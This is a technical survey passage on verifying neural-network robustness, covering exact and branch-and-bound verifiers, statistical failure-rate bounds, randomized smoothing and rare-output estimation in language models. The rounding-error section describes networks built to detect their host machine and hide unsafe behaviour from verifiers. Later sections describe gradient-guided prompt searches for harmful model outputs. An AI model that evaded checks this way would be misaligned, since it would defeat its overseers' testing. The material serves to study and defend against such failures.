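Splitting the inputs works for any network that the program can bound, but termination also requires the bounds to become exact as the boxes shrink. The Lipschitz bounds of Entesari and colleagues meet this condition. If the bound were 0.3 too low on every box, however small, splitting could never prove that a network with a minimum margin of 0.2 is safe.

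The number of boxes can also grow exponentially with the number of inputs, like the number of points in a grid. Input splitting therefore suits networks with few inputs, while ReLU splitting can handle thousands of inputs if few units are undecided.

### Why the worst case is exponential

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, as Strong, Wu and colleagues (2020) note in *Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks*. A short construction with 3-SAT, the logic problem described in the DeepGO discussion, shows why verification is hard.

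Give each logical variable an input x_i between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for true. For each clause j, let s_j be the sum of its three terms, using x_i for a variable and 1 − x_i for its negation. Assume that the three variables in a clause are different. The margin is

f(x) = Σ_i [x_i − ReLU(2x_i − 1)] + Σ_j ReLU(1 − s_j) − 0.5

The expression in square brackets is the distance from x_i to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. The second sum penalises clauses that have no true term. Both sums are zero at any assignment that satisfies the formula, and the margin there is −0.5.

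If no assignment satisfies the formula, the margin is at least 0.5 everywhere. To see this, round every x_i to the nearer of 0 and 1, and let D be the total distance moved. Some clause fails after rounding, so all three of its terms round to zero and their sum before rounding was at most D. That clause contributes at least 1 − D to the second sum, and the first sum equals D, so the two sums add up to at least 1.

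A program that could always verify such networks quickly could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. The construction needs only one hidden layer. The problem is also in NP, because a linear program can quickly check whether a given combination of ReLU states contains a counterexample. This does not imply that a typical trained network is hard to verify, and verifiers depend on typical networks being easier than the worst case.

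### Mixed-integer programming

Instead of writing its own search, a tester can hand the whole problem to a general-purpose solver. As in LipMIP, each undecided ReLU has an on-off variable b that must be 0 or 1. If z is the unit's input, with range l to u, and y is its output, the constraints are

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ ub, y ≤ z − l(1 − b)

When b = 1, the second and fourth constraints force y to equal z. When b = 0, the first and third force y to be zero. The solver runs its own branch and bound on the binary variables. To get a lower bound, it lets b take fractional values, which gives the same straight line above the ReLU as before.

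A mixed-integer solver can minimise the margin directly, while many verifiers only determine whether a counterexample exists. A tester can still find f* with such a verifier by checking whether the margin can fall below a threshold and repeatedly halving the range that contains f*. Narrowing the range by a factor of 1,000 takes ten runs, and Strong and colleagues point out that these runs repeat much of the same work. They instead built the minimisation into Marabou, a verifier that splits on ReLU states. Their version was faster than the mixed-integer program MIPVerify on some problems and slower on others.

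### Networks without ReLUs

Polynomial networks multiply quantities computed from the input instead of using activation functions, so they have no on and off states to split. Abad Rocamora, Sahin and colleagues (2022), in *Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks*, verify them by repeatedly splitting a box of inputs in half along its longest side.

Their lower bound comes from adding a term that makes the margin convex. On a box where x_i ranges from l_i to u_i, they define

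g(x) = f(x) + α Σ_i (x_i − l_i)(x_i − u_i)

Each product is zero or negative inside the box, so g is never above f. The added term curves upwards, and a large enough α cancels any downward curvature in f. The smallest sufficient α is half the size of the most negative curvature on the box, or zero if f has no negative curvature there. The method uses interval arithmetic to compute a value that is guaranteed to be large enough. Because g is then convex, PGD converges to its global minimum, which is a lower bound on f*.

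For f(x) = 1.2 − x² on the interval from −1 to 1, the curvature is −2, so α = 1. Then

g(x) = 1.2 − x² + (x + 1)(x − 1) = 0.2

which is the exact minimum. In general, g can be below f by up to

(α/4) × Σ_i (u_i − l_i)²

This is the condition that input splitting needs. Halving every side of a box divides the possible error by four, so the bounds become exact as the boxes shrink and the search reaches any tolerance in finite time. (A run of PGD that stops early ends slightly above the minimum of g. To certify the bound, the program has to subtract a limit on that error.)

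By this formula, the method is probably more practical when the inputs can move only slightly. If each of 784 pixels may move by 0.01, the first bound is too low by at most 0.08α, which may need little splitting. If each may move by 0.1, the bound can be too low by up to 7.8α, and reducing that error by splitting 784 inputs could take an astronomical number of boxes.

According to Abad Rocamora and colleagues, the method could in theory verify any twice-differentiable network, including those with smooth activations such as the sigmoid, but not ReLU networks, whose slope jumps. For a smooth activation, splitting a unit's range makes the linear bounds tighter but never exact. The search is then complete only up to a tolerance, and it is no longer guaranteed to finish after finitely many on-off cases.

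### E-Globe

E-Globe, the program by Li and colleagues, looks for good upper bounds as well as good lower bounds. β-CROWN supplies the lower bounds. For the upper bounds, the program describes each undecided ReLU by splitting its input z into a positive part p and a negative part q:

z = p − q, output = p, p ≥ 0, q ≥ 0, pq = 0

The last condition forces one of the two parts to be zero, so these constraints describe the ReLU exactly. A nonlinear solver then looks for an input with a low margin. Any solution that meets the constraints is a real input with its real margin, so it gives a valid upper bound. In practice, the program lets pq be up to 0.00001, and Li and colleagues report that this changes the bound by less than 0.00001.

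The solver is local, so it can miss the global minimum. Li and colleagues prove that if no ReLU's input is zero at the solution and a standard technical condition holds, the solution is the global minimum for its combination of ReLU states. Other combinations may have lower minima. In the main example, if x ranges from 0.3 to 1, the solver can stop at x = 0.3, where the margin is 0.3 and no ReLU's input is zero. This is the lowest margin for that combination, but the counterexample is at x = 0.9.

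For a network with two hidden layers of 256 units each, the solver still came very close to the minimum on the first 100 CIFAR-10 images.

| Measure | PGD | E-Globe's upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Images with a bound, pixels moving by up to 0.01 | 21% | 100% |
| Average error | 0.17 | 0.0005 |
| Images with a bound, pixels moving by up to 0.03 | 42% | 100% |
| Average error | 0.204 | 0.003 |

The percentages for PGD are low partly because Li and colleagues count its result only when it finds a counterexample. PGD was much faster, at 0.002 seconds on average. E-Globe's solver took up to about 30 seconds on problems with fewer than about 180 undecided ReLUs. A mixed-integer solver was typically 100 times slower on problems with more than about 120 undecided ReLUs, and many of its runs reached the limit of 2,500 seconds. The errors for those images may be less reliable, since the exact minimum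 is hard to establish when the run doesn't finish.

These figures are for the upper bound only. The evidence for the full search comes from a single image, on which the mixed-integer solver took over 2,000 seconds. E-Globe closed the gap mainly by raising the lower bound, because its upper bound was close to f* from the start. Li and colleagues report that E-Globe was 100 to 1,000 times faster than mixed-integer solvers, depending on the tolerance ε, which they varied from 0.01 to 1. The speed-up was greatest at the loosest tolerances, which may be too coarse to determine the sign of f*.

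E-Globe stops when it has determined the sign of f*, when the gap is at most ε, or when it reaches a limit on the number of rounds. It can therefore stop while zero still lies between its bounds, so it is incomplete in the verification literature's sense, and Li and colleagues classify it as incomplete. Without the round limit, it would be complete in Neumaier's sense.

The published algorithm appears to contain a misprint. After a split, it raises the overall lower bound to the larger of the two new bounds. If one half had a bound of 0.2 and the other −0.1, this rule would declare the network safe. The correct overall bound is the lowest bound among the regions still open.

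### Choosing what to split and where to search next

The choice of which ReLU to split affects how quickly the bounds improve. Filtered smart branching, a common rule, gives every undecided ReLU a rough score, computes a quick bound for the best few candidates, and splits the one with the largest estimated improvement. E-Globe adds a bonus for splits that match the ReLU states at the best input found so far. On its test image, this raised the lower bound noticeably faster after about 200 rounds.

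The order in which the search visits regions matters mainly when the network is unsafe, because a single counterexample ends the search, while a proof of safety has to deal with every region. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where the two halves of a problem have lower bounds of −2.52 and −2.65. Its program, ABONN, explores the half with the smaller bound, −2.65, first and finds a counterexample with two fewer bound computations than a search that treats both halves alike.

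ABONN scores each open region by a weighted sum of its depth in the tree of splits and how far its lower bound is below zero. Depth is included because bounds on heavily split regions have less error, so a negative bound there is more likely to mean that the true minimum is negative. ABONN also explores some regions with low scores, in case the score is misleading. On 552 problems, it was up to 24.7 times faster than existing verifiers.

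Oliva, the program by Zhang and colleagues, uses the same score. One version always follows the higher score, while the other, based on simulated annealing, sometimes picks a branch at random, but does so less often as the search goes on. Completeness does not depend on the cooling schedule here, because the tree is finite and the search discards a region only after proving it safe.

The table shows how many of 690 problems the greedy version solved within 1,000 seconds each. α,β-CROWN is a verifier that uses β-CROWN bounds, and NeuralSAT combines branch and bound with methods from logic solvers.

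| Network | ReLUs | Problems | Plain branch and bound | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | Oliva, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers | 512 | 100 | 96 | 87 | 99 | 95 |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 1,024 | 78 | 65 | 44 | 54 | 67 |
| CIFAR-10, base | 3,172 | 173 | 42 | 58 | 70 | 154 |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 6,244 | 196 | 40 | 63 | 65 | 131 |
| CIFAR-10, deep | 6,756 | 143 | 33 | 55 | 55 | 92 |

Oliva solved 78% of the problems, compared with 40% for plain branch and bound. Both used the same bounds and the same rule for choosing ReLUs, so the difference comes from the order of the search. Most of the gain should therefore be on unsafe networks, and Zhang and colleagues find that Oliva is most efficient there. The median speed-up was 2.2, but on at least one problem Oliva took about 50 times as long as the plain search, even though Zhang and colleagues argue that reordering cannot make the search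 much slower.

The comparison with α,β-CROWN is weaker evidence because the tests ran on an eight-core machine, while β-CROWN benefits greatly from a graphics processor. Zhang and colleagues also chose the size of the allowed change for each image so that plain branch and bound had to split at least once, which left out the easiest problems.

The yearly verification competition, VNN-COMP, is designed to avoid such differences. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on eight teams, 16 regular benchmarks and nine extended ones. All the programs ran on machines of equal cost, and the teams had to choose their settings before the organisers published the final test problems.

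### Properties that compare two inputs

Robustness around one image concerns a single run of the network at a time. Global robustness compares two runs. It requires that for any two inputs in a set that differ by at most ε in every coordinate, one chosen output differ by at most δ. The margin is then

δ − |N(x) − N(x′)|

where N is the output and the search varies both x and x′. A proof of this property also gives useful global information for black-box search. If N is itself a classification margin, it shows that a grid with covering radius ε cannot miss the minimum by more than δ.

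SABRE, the program in the 2026 paper by Fukuda and colleagues, verifies this property by tracking the difference between the two runs at every unit. It splits on which run has the larger input to a ReLU, rather than on whether the ReLU is on or off. This split tightens the bounds on the difference directly.

These splits do not make the problem linear, so SABRE is not complete. Suppose a ReLU's input is larger by 0.5 in one run than in the other. The outputs are equal if both inputs are negative and differ by 0.5 if both are positive. Knowing which input is larger does not determine which case applies, so some bounding error can remain even after every such split has been made.

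Fukuda and colleagues tested SABRE on 817 problems with networks of 305 to 9,518 neurons and time limits of seven minutes to two hours. The bounding method RaVeN solved 115 problems without splitting. Of the remaining 702, SABRE solved 204, while two versions that split on individual ReLUs solved 93 and 98. SABRE and RaVeN together left 61% of the 817 problems unsolved.

SABRE did worse than both rivals on CIFAR-10, solving 23 additional problems while they solved 28 and 31. It fell behind at the smallest ε, 1/256, where it solved five problems and the others solved 16 each, but it led at 3/256, where it solved eight and the others four each. The search on the image networks was also global only in a limited sense, because both inputs had to lie within at most 12/256 of the same starting image.

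### Rounding errors

All these proofs concern the network as a mathematical function, but the deployed network is a computer program that rounds its results. Single-precision arithmetic, a common choice for neural networks, keeps about seven significant digits. Suppose that a layer adds three numbers in this order:

100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000

The exact answer is 1. In single precision, the first addition rounds to 100,000,000, losing the 1, and the final answer is 0. If the machine adds the two large numbers first, the answer is 1. A network whose margin is this sum minus 0.5 is therefore safe on one machine and unsafe on another.

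Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, show that rounding can invalidate proofs about an ordinary trained network. They develop an efficient search for inputs that contradict a complete verifier's robustness results. They also construct networks for which an incomplete verifier gives wrong results. They conclude that a verifier must account for rounding in both its own calculations and the network's, either exactly or with a safe allowance.

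Some verifiers always round lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so their bounds on the exact margin are valid despite their own rounding errors. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that the deployed network's margin may still lie outside those bounds, so a search that is rigorous for the mathematical function can be wrong about the program. In the example, a verifier that works in double precision correctly computes the sum as exactly 1, but the deployed program may return 0.

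Szász and colleagues built networks that exploit this difference. The networks detect features of the machine they run on, such as its arithmetic precision and the order of its additions, and change their behaviour accordingly. Every verifier tested was vulnerable. This matters most when the tester does not trust the network's supplier, since a developer could hide unsafe behaviour that appears only after deployment.

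A tester can reduce the risk by requiring the certified lower bound to exceed a limit on the deployed program's rounding error, not just zero. For a single sum, a standard limit for any order of addition is about 6 × 10^−8 times the number of additions times the sum of the terms' absolute values. In the example, this is about 24, so the tester would not accept a margin of 0.5. In a deep network, each layer magnifies the errors of earlier layers, so a safe allowance may exceed the margin. Szász and colleagues argue that proving safety for the deployed program is significantly harder computationally than proving it for the mathematical function. A counterexample is easier to confirm, because the tester can run the deployed program on it.

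## Bounding the share of inputs that fail

For most large networks nobody can prove that no counterexample exists. A tester can still ask how common counterexamples are. The question is then no longer whether any allowed input fails, but what share of inputs fails when they come at random from a stated distribution D:

p = probability that f(x) < 0 for an input x drawn from D

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, proposed p as a measure of robustness. They argue that most applications can accept some risk, and that labelling a network "unsafe" doesn't show how unsafe it is. In the one-dimensional example, with D uniform on the interval, p is 1/15.

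### The bound from N samples without a failure

Suppose the tester draws N independent inputs from D and none of them fails. As with random restarts, the probability of this is (1 − p)^N, which equals 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

because ln 20 is about 3. Any larger p would make a clean run rarer than that, so the tester can state with 95% confidence that p is at most about 3/N. For example, 3,000 clean samples give a bound of 0.1%. For 99.9% confidence, the 3 becomes 6.9.

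The input dimension does not appear in this formula because the formula treats each sample only as a pass or a fail, like the toss of a biased coin. For the same reason, the bound requires neither a Lipschitz constant nor access to the weights.

An unlucky batch of random queries gives a false bound. In the one-dimensional example, p is 6.7%, but a tester whose 44 queries all missed the counterexamples would state that it is at most 6.6%.

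### What an adversary can still find

An adversary needs only one failing input and can sometimes find it even when such inputs are extremely rare. Suppose an image has 784 pixels, and its margin is 392 plus the sum of the changes to the pixels, each between −1 and 1. Setting every change to −1 gives a margin of −392, and a gradient attack finds this input in one sign step. Random changes mostly cancel out. Their sum has a standard deviation of about 16, and a failure requires a sum below −392, which is 24 standard deviations below zero. The share of inputs that fail, p, is therefore less than 10^−100, and random testing has almost no chance of finding one.

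A Lipschitz constant K turns a bound on p into a bound on f*, much as it did for plain random sampling, but the dimension then comes back. Let X be the unit cube, with D uniform and distance measured by the largest change to any one input. If f* = −m, every input closer than m/K to the worst one also fails. These inputs fill at least (m/K)^d of the cube, the smallest case being a worst input in a corner. A bound of 3/N on p therefore gives

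m ≤ K × (3/N)^(1/d)

For 3,000 samples, this is 0.001K with one input, 0.5K with ten and 0.99K with 784. The margin can change by at most K across the whole cube, so the last figure is almost useless.

Webb and colleagues accept that when there is an effective adversary, the distance to the nearest counterexample may matter more than how common counterexamples are, and that the counterexamples may even have probability zero under D.

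### Why an optimiser's queries do not count

The derivation multiplies N equal factors of 1 − p, which requires independent draws from D. An optimiser's queries are not independent, because it chooses each input based on the earlier ones. In the one-dimensional example, the downhill search that gets stuck near x = 0.2 could make 1,000 queries there without finding a failure. The formula would then give a bound of 0.3%, although the true share is 6.7%.

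A successful optimiser can also lead us to overestimate the share of inputs that fail, because it encounters failures far more often than random sampling would. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about automated red teaming, the search for prompts that make a language model misbehave. Such a search finds severe failures but does not show how probable they are.

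A tester can break the assumption without an optimiser, by repairing the network after a failure and retesting it on the same samples. The repaired network depends on those samples, so they are no longer a random test of it.

Independent restarts bound the share of starting points from which an attack succeeds, rather than the share of inputs that fail. If N attacks from independent random starting points all fail, then with 95% confidence the attack succeeds from at most 3/N of starting points.

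Importance sampling corrects for a biased choice of inputs if the tester knows the bias. The tester draws from another distribution q, under which failures are more common, and gives each failure the weight D(x)/q(x). In the one-dimensional example, a third of the inputs between 0.8 and 1 fail. Sampling only there makes each of those inputs five times as likely as under D, so each failure gets a weight of 1/5, and the estimate averages 1/3 × 1/5 = 1/15. This average is correct only because no inputs below 0.8 fail, since the tester never samples there.

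### Multilevel splitting

When p is about 10^−10, direct sampling needs tens of billions of queries to find even one failure reliably. Multilevel splitting, a method that dates from 1951, breaks the rare event into a chain of more common ones. Webb and colleagues adapted it to neural networks:

1. Draw N inputs from D and query them.
2. Choose a level such that a fixed fraction of the margins, say a tenth, are at or below it. If that level would be negative, use zero.
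3. Discard the inputs above the level and replace them with copies of the survivors.
4. Move each copy by many random steps, refusing any step that takes the margin above the level. The steps are designed so that the copies spread out as D would, restricted to inputs below the level.
5. Return to step 2 until the level reaches zero.

The estimate of p is the product of the fractions that survived. In the one-dimensional example, a fifth of the interval has a margin of 0.2 or less, and a third of that fifth fails, so the estimate is again 1/15. If a tenth survives at each level, the estimate after ten levels is 10^−10.

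Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already settled 500 of the network's properties and found counterexamples to 172. Using 10,000 inputs and 1,000 steps per level, splitting found a counterexample for each of the 172 and gave an estimate of zero for the other 328. Direct sampling with 10 billion queries missed eight of the 172. A typical splitting run took about three seconds, compared with three minutes for direct sampling. On an image classifier with two million weights, splitting took 5 to 15 minutes per estimate and agreed with direct sampling wherever the failures were common enough to compare.

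The theory behind these estimates is weaker than the results suggest. If step 4 samples perfectly and the margin has a continuous distribution, the estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over many runs equals p. Real random walks only approximate perfect sampling. Even an unbiased method can return zero in most runs when p is positive. Suppose the right-hand valley of the example were a thousand times narrower. With N = 100, the first draws would all miss it about 97% of the time. The survivors would then gather around x = 0.2, and the level would never fall below 0.2 unless a random step landed in the narrow valley.

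To stop such runs, the program returns zero once its running estimate falls below a threshold, which in one experiment was e^−250, or about 10^−109. A returned zero does not show that p itself is below the threshold. Only the samples from step 1 are certain to be independent draws from D, and 10,000 of them without a failure support an upper bound on p of 0.03%.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing uses random samples to get a worst-case guarantee, but the guarantee covers a smoothed version of the network rather than the original network. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) classify an input x by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, many times, and returning the class that the original network gives most often.

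If the network gives class A to a share p_A of the noisy copies, with p_A above one half, the smoothed classifier returns A for every input within a Euclidean distance of

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A)

where Φ⁻¹(p_A) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a bell-shaped variable stays below with probability p_A. Moving x by some distance moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. The network most vulnerable to this has a flat boundary straight ahead. If a share p_A of the cloud is on the near side, the boundary is σΦ⁻¹(p_A) away, and moving x that far puts half the cloud across it.

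The tester can bound p_A with the zero-failure formula. If σ is 0.5 and 1,000 noisy copies all get class A, then p_A is at least 0.997 with 95% confidence. Φ⁻¹(0.997) is 2.75, so R is about 1.37. If 100,000 copies all got class A, R would rise only to about 2. The tester must pick class A beforehand, for instance from a separate batch of copies, so that the choice doesn't depend on the samples used to test it.

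No attack within R changes the smoothed answer. The tester controls the noise that produces the random inputs, so an adversary can move the centre of those inputs but cannot choose the noise. The 95% covers only the risk of drawing an unrepresentative batch.

The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, not to the original network. In the one-dimensional example with σ = 0.1, the network is wrong at x = 0.9, but 74% of the noisy copies fall outside the narrow range of counterexamples, so the smoothed classifier is correct at that point, with a certified radius of 0.064. It is also correct at every other x. A tester who certified the smoothed classifier but deployed the original network would be using a network that has counterexamples. Deploying the smoothed classifier instead requires running the network many times for each answer.

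Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet for changes of Euclidean length below 0.5, when no other certified defence was practical on images of that size. A change of length 0.5 could alter one pixel value by half its range, or every value in a 224 × 224 colour image by about a third of one grey level.

### Rare outputs of language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested whether other methods can estimate probabilities too small for direct sampling. They used transformers with one, two and four layers, and drew inputs from eight distributions with independent tokens. The rare event was the network ranking a particular token as the most likely to come next. They chose tokens for which this probability was between 10^−9 and 10^−5, as measured on 4.3 billion samples, and allowed each method about 65,536 runs of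 the network. If the event never occurs in a direct sample of that size, the resulting upper bound on its probability is only 4.6 × 10^−5.

Two methods use importance sampling guided by gradients. One changes the probabilities of the tokens separately, while the other takes a random walk through whole inputs and can account for interactions between tokens. A third method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, does not need to find a failing input. It records the network's internal activations just before the output and splits each into two parts, a component along a direction that favours the target token and the remainder. Pairing every component with every remainder turns 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. This assumes that the two parts are independent, but the method only ensures that they are uncorrelated.

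The table converts the reported squared errors in the logarithm into typical factors by which the estimates were wrong.

| Method | One layer | Four layers |
|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 13 | 14 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 7 | 9 |
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 4 | 7 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 6 | 5 |

These errors are smaller than they would be in practice, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's output with a formula fitted to the known answers. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody has those answers in practice. They find that without the adjustment, importance sampling often returns zero for the rarest tokens, and Quadratic Logit Decomposition tends to overestimate. Their method applies multilevel splitting to the activations, using a fitted distribution in place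 of the true one. It was usually the most accurate when overestimates and underestimates were penalised about equally, but did worse than Quadratic Logit Decomposition when underestimates were penalised much more. They used the same small networks and describe the result as estimation, not certification.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) worked with commercial models and extrapolated to larger numbers of queries. For each query, they measured the probability that the model's answer shows some harmful behaviour. They assumed that the logarithm of the highest such probability follows a power law in the number of queries. Suppose the highest probability is 10^−6 among 100 queries and 10^−4 among 1,000. Under the power law, the exponent shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase in queries, so the forecast for 10,000 queries is 10^−2.7, or about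 0.2%.

They fitted this law to the ten highest values in each test set and used it to forecast the highest value among up to 90,000 later queries from at most 1,000 test queries. For requests about dangerous chemicals and biological agents, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, and 34% were too low. The method assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, and that adversaries do not adapt.

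*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to a fixed query. The method samples from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and reweights the results, which took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling. Rewording a query, even with no intent to attack, could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so the measured share of failures can depend heavily on the distribution of inputs.

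Eshra and colleagues applied multilevel splitting to ten open-weight models and two commercial ones, using prompts built from random points in a smaller model's space of token representations. They estimated that 1.3% of such prompts lead GPT-5.4 to produce at least 20,000 tokens, compared with 0.03% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Using a different smaller model changed some estimates for the open-weight models by up to a factor of 100, so they present the figures as a way to compare models, not as rates to expect in use. They checked four of the estimates against direct sampling and do not claim accuracy for much rarer events.

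### Ordinary use and attack

Webb and colleagues make a good case for such estimates where failures arise by chance. A manufacturer of self-driving cars cannot hope for a perfect object classifier, so it needs to know whether the classifier fails rarely enough. A bound on p is more helpful the more closely the inputs in use resemble those in the test. If no input is more than c times as likely in use as under D, the share of failures in use is at most 3c/N, at 95% confidence. With three million clean samples and c = 10, this bound is one in 100,000. That may be acceptable for a system that answers a thousand queries a year, but a system that answers a billion could still fail 10,000 times.

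An attack is the extreme case because the adversary puts all the probability on one input, so c is one divided by that input's probability under D. If D makes all black-and-white images of MNIST size equally likely, c is the number of such images, 2^784, and the bound would rule out an attack only after more than 3 × 2^784 samples.

Wu and Hilton hope to get around this by estimating the probability of failure without sampling any failures. They would choose a distribution that gives every possible input some probability, however small, and then look for any sign of catastrophic behaviour under it. Their example of what is possible in principle is a model that computes a cryptographic hash. Finding an input that produces a particular output is infeasible, but treating the hash as random immediately gives that output's probability. For trained networks, the independence assumption is much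 less accurate. When Wu and Hilton gave Quadratic Logit Decomposition many more samples, its errors levelled off above those of importance sampling, so more computation alone would not make it reliable enough to rule out an attack.

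## Very large models

The guarantees for black-box search depend on the input dimension, the Lipschitz constant K and the tolerance, but not on the number of weights. A tester can therefore search the inputs of a huge network if only a few quantities vary, as Wang and colleagues did with GeoRobust, but can't search those of even a tiny network if every pixel may change.

White-box methods do depend on the size of the network, because they have to bound what every layer computes.

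### What scale does to each assumption

Even a short prompt can give a language model a large input dimension. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 124 million weights, each token's vector has 768 numbers, so a search that may vary all of them has 15,360 inputs for a 20-token prompt.

A usable K is harder to find for larger models because they usually have more layers, and the product of the layers' constants grows exponentially with depth. Attention makes this worse. Each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers has 12 attention heads, which compute separate weighted averages over the tokens in parallel. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, calculated how far these weights could move. If every token's vector may change by 1% of its length, the certified range for the weight on some token typically spans a factor of about 14. For 2%, the factor is about 190.

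Each query also takes more computation. A model with 1,000 times as many weights needs roughly 1,000 times as much arithmetic per token, if it uses all of them for every token. The same compute budget therefore allows a thousandth as many queries. After N queries with d inputs, the best tolerance a search can guarantee in the worst case is about K/(2N^(1/d)). Dividing N by 1,000 makes this tolerance 1,000 times worse with one input, 5.6 times worse with four and twice as bad with ten. The loss is small with ten inputs because the tolerance was already poor. Even a billion queries would guarantee a tolerance of only about K/16.

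The memory needed for tight bounds grows with the length of the prompt. Ataei's certificate for a single GPT-2 head uses a square matrix with about 193 rows per token. The calculation took a median of 22 seconds with five tokens, and 382 seconds and up to 18 gigabytes of memory with 13 tokens. For 1,000 tokens, the matrix alone would fill about 300 gigabytes, and GPT-2 small has 144 heads. Ataei also describes a version with many small matrices, whose total size grows only in proportion to the number of tokens, but has not measured how much accuracy this version loses.

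The number of undecided units grows too. GPT-2 small has 3,072 nonlinear units per layer for every token, or about 737,000 across its 12 layers for a 20-token prompt. If these units were ReLUs and 1% of them were undecided, branch and bound would have to check up to 10^2219 cases. GPT-2's units are smooth, however, so splitting their ranges never makes them exactly linear.

Exact solvers also have trouble with standard transformers because, as *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) points out, softmax and layer normalisation, the rescaling step between layers, involve exponentials and divisions that linear constraints cannot express exactly. For these networks, the paper combines CROWN's bounds with a gradient attack. The true safe radius lies between the largest radius the bounds can certify and the smallest at which the attack succeeds.

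### Why attention is hard to bound

An attention head computes its output at one token at a time, which can be called the reading token. It compares the reading token with each token j to get a score s_j, and reads a value h_j from token j. Its output is the average of the values, weighted by the exponentials of the scores:

(e^{s_1} h_1 + … + e^{s_n} h_n) / (e^{s_1} + … + e^{s_n})

Ataei shows that the softmax weighting is not the main difficulty. Suppose that the reading token is fixed. The output can then reach a level p exactly when the allowed tokens can make this sum zero or more:

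e^{s_1}(h_1 − p) + … + e^{s_n}(h_n − p)

Each term depends on only one token, so a program can maximise the terms separately and then find the largest p that works. This quickly gives the exact worst case.

The same rearrangement works for lists of substitute tokens. Suppose a prompt has 20 positions with ten options each, which makes 10^20 possible prompts. A program can try each of the ten options for the reading token and choose the best option at every other position separately. This requires computing about 1,900 terms for each trial value of p. The shortcut applies only to heads in the first layer, because later layers read vectors that already mix information from several tokens.

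When the reading token varies continuously along with the others, each score is a product of two changing quantities. Ataei proves that the problem is then NP-hard even with two tokens, if every number in their vectors has its own allowed range. Once the scores can change by a constant amount, no efficient method can find even a good approximation in the worst case.

Ataei also used the exact solutions to check local search, which is rarely possible. In 2,880 test cases with a fixed reading token, local search from several starting points found the true worst case every time, to within a billionth of the spread of the values. Local search therefore seems to work very well on single heads. Nobody can run the same check on a whole language model, because it requires exact solutions.

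Most verifiers for transformers bound one operation at a time, and the errors add up. Layer normalisation, for example, computes the variance of the 768 numbers in a vector. If the vector may move by a Euclidean distance ρ, any one number's deviation from the mean may change by almost ρ, but the deviations cannot all change that much at once. A method that bounds the 768 squared deviations separately and adds the maxima gets a second-order error term 767 times as large as necessary.

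Ataei found that CROWN's bounds on the nonlinear part of GPT-2's layers were typically more than 100 times too large. For single heads, where all tokens could move by 1%, CROWN's error was typically 22 times that of Ataei's certificate. But CROWN took at most about 0.02 seconds, compared with 22 seconds for the certificate, so a search that needs thousands of bounds might still do better with CROWN.

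### Searching over prompts

There are finitely many prompts up to any given length, so a tester could in principle query them all. If the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, this search is complete. It also doesn't need to account for rounding separately, because it runs the deployed program itself.

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 1,000 queries per second, an exhaustive search over one free token takes 100 seconds. A search over two takes 116 days, and over three about 32,000 years. Twenty free tokens give 10^100 possible prompts. Exhaustive search is practical only when the tester restricts the prompts, for example to a template with five gaps and ten options for each. This template gives 100,000 prompts, whatever the size of the model, and the guarantee covers only those prompts.

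Gradients can guide a search through a larger set. Although tokens are discrete, the margin is a smooth or piecewise smooth function of their vectors. If the current token has vector a and a possible replacement has vector b, the gradient predicts that the swap will change the margin by

∇f(a) · (b − a)

One gradient scores every possible replacement at a position, so the search can query the model on the most promising ones.

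The prediction assumes that the margin is linear from a to b. In the main one-dimensional example, suppose that only three inputs are real tokens, at 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9. At 0.5 the margin is 0.5 and the slope is 1. The gradient correctly predicts a margin of 0.2 at the second token, but it predicts 0.9 at the third, where the true margin is −0.1, so the search would rank this counterexample last.

A search that changes one token at a time can also get stuck at a local minimum. A 20-token prompt has about two million neighbours that differ in one token. Even if a tester queries all of them and none has a lower margin, a better prompt may differ in two tokens. The gradient gives no lower bound on the margin of unqueried prompts, so the search result is only an upper bound on f*.

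### Sampled answers and AI judges

Language models usually choose each token of an answer at random, according to probabilities that the network computes. The same prompt can then get a harmless answer once and a harmful one the next time. To get a fixed margin, the tester can use the probability q(x) of a harmful answer to prompt x. If the tester accepts at most 2%, the margin is

f(x) = 0.02 − q(x)

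The tester can only estimate q(x) from a sample of answers, so the lowest observed margin is no longer a certain upper bound on f*. Suppose a search draws 100 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, all of them safe, with a true q of 1%. About three prompts will still produce five or more harmful answers by chance and look like clear counterexamples. The tester can correct this by drawing new answers to the worst prompts before reporting them.

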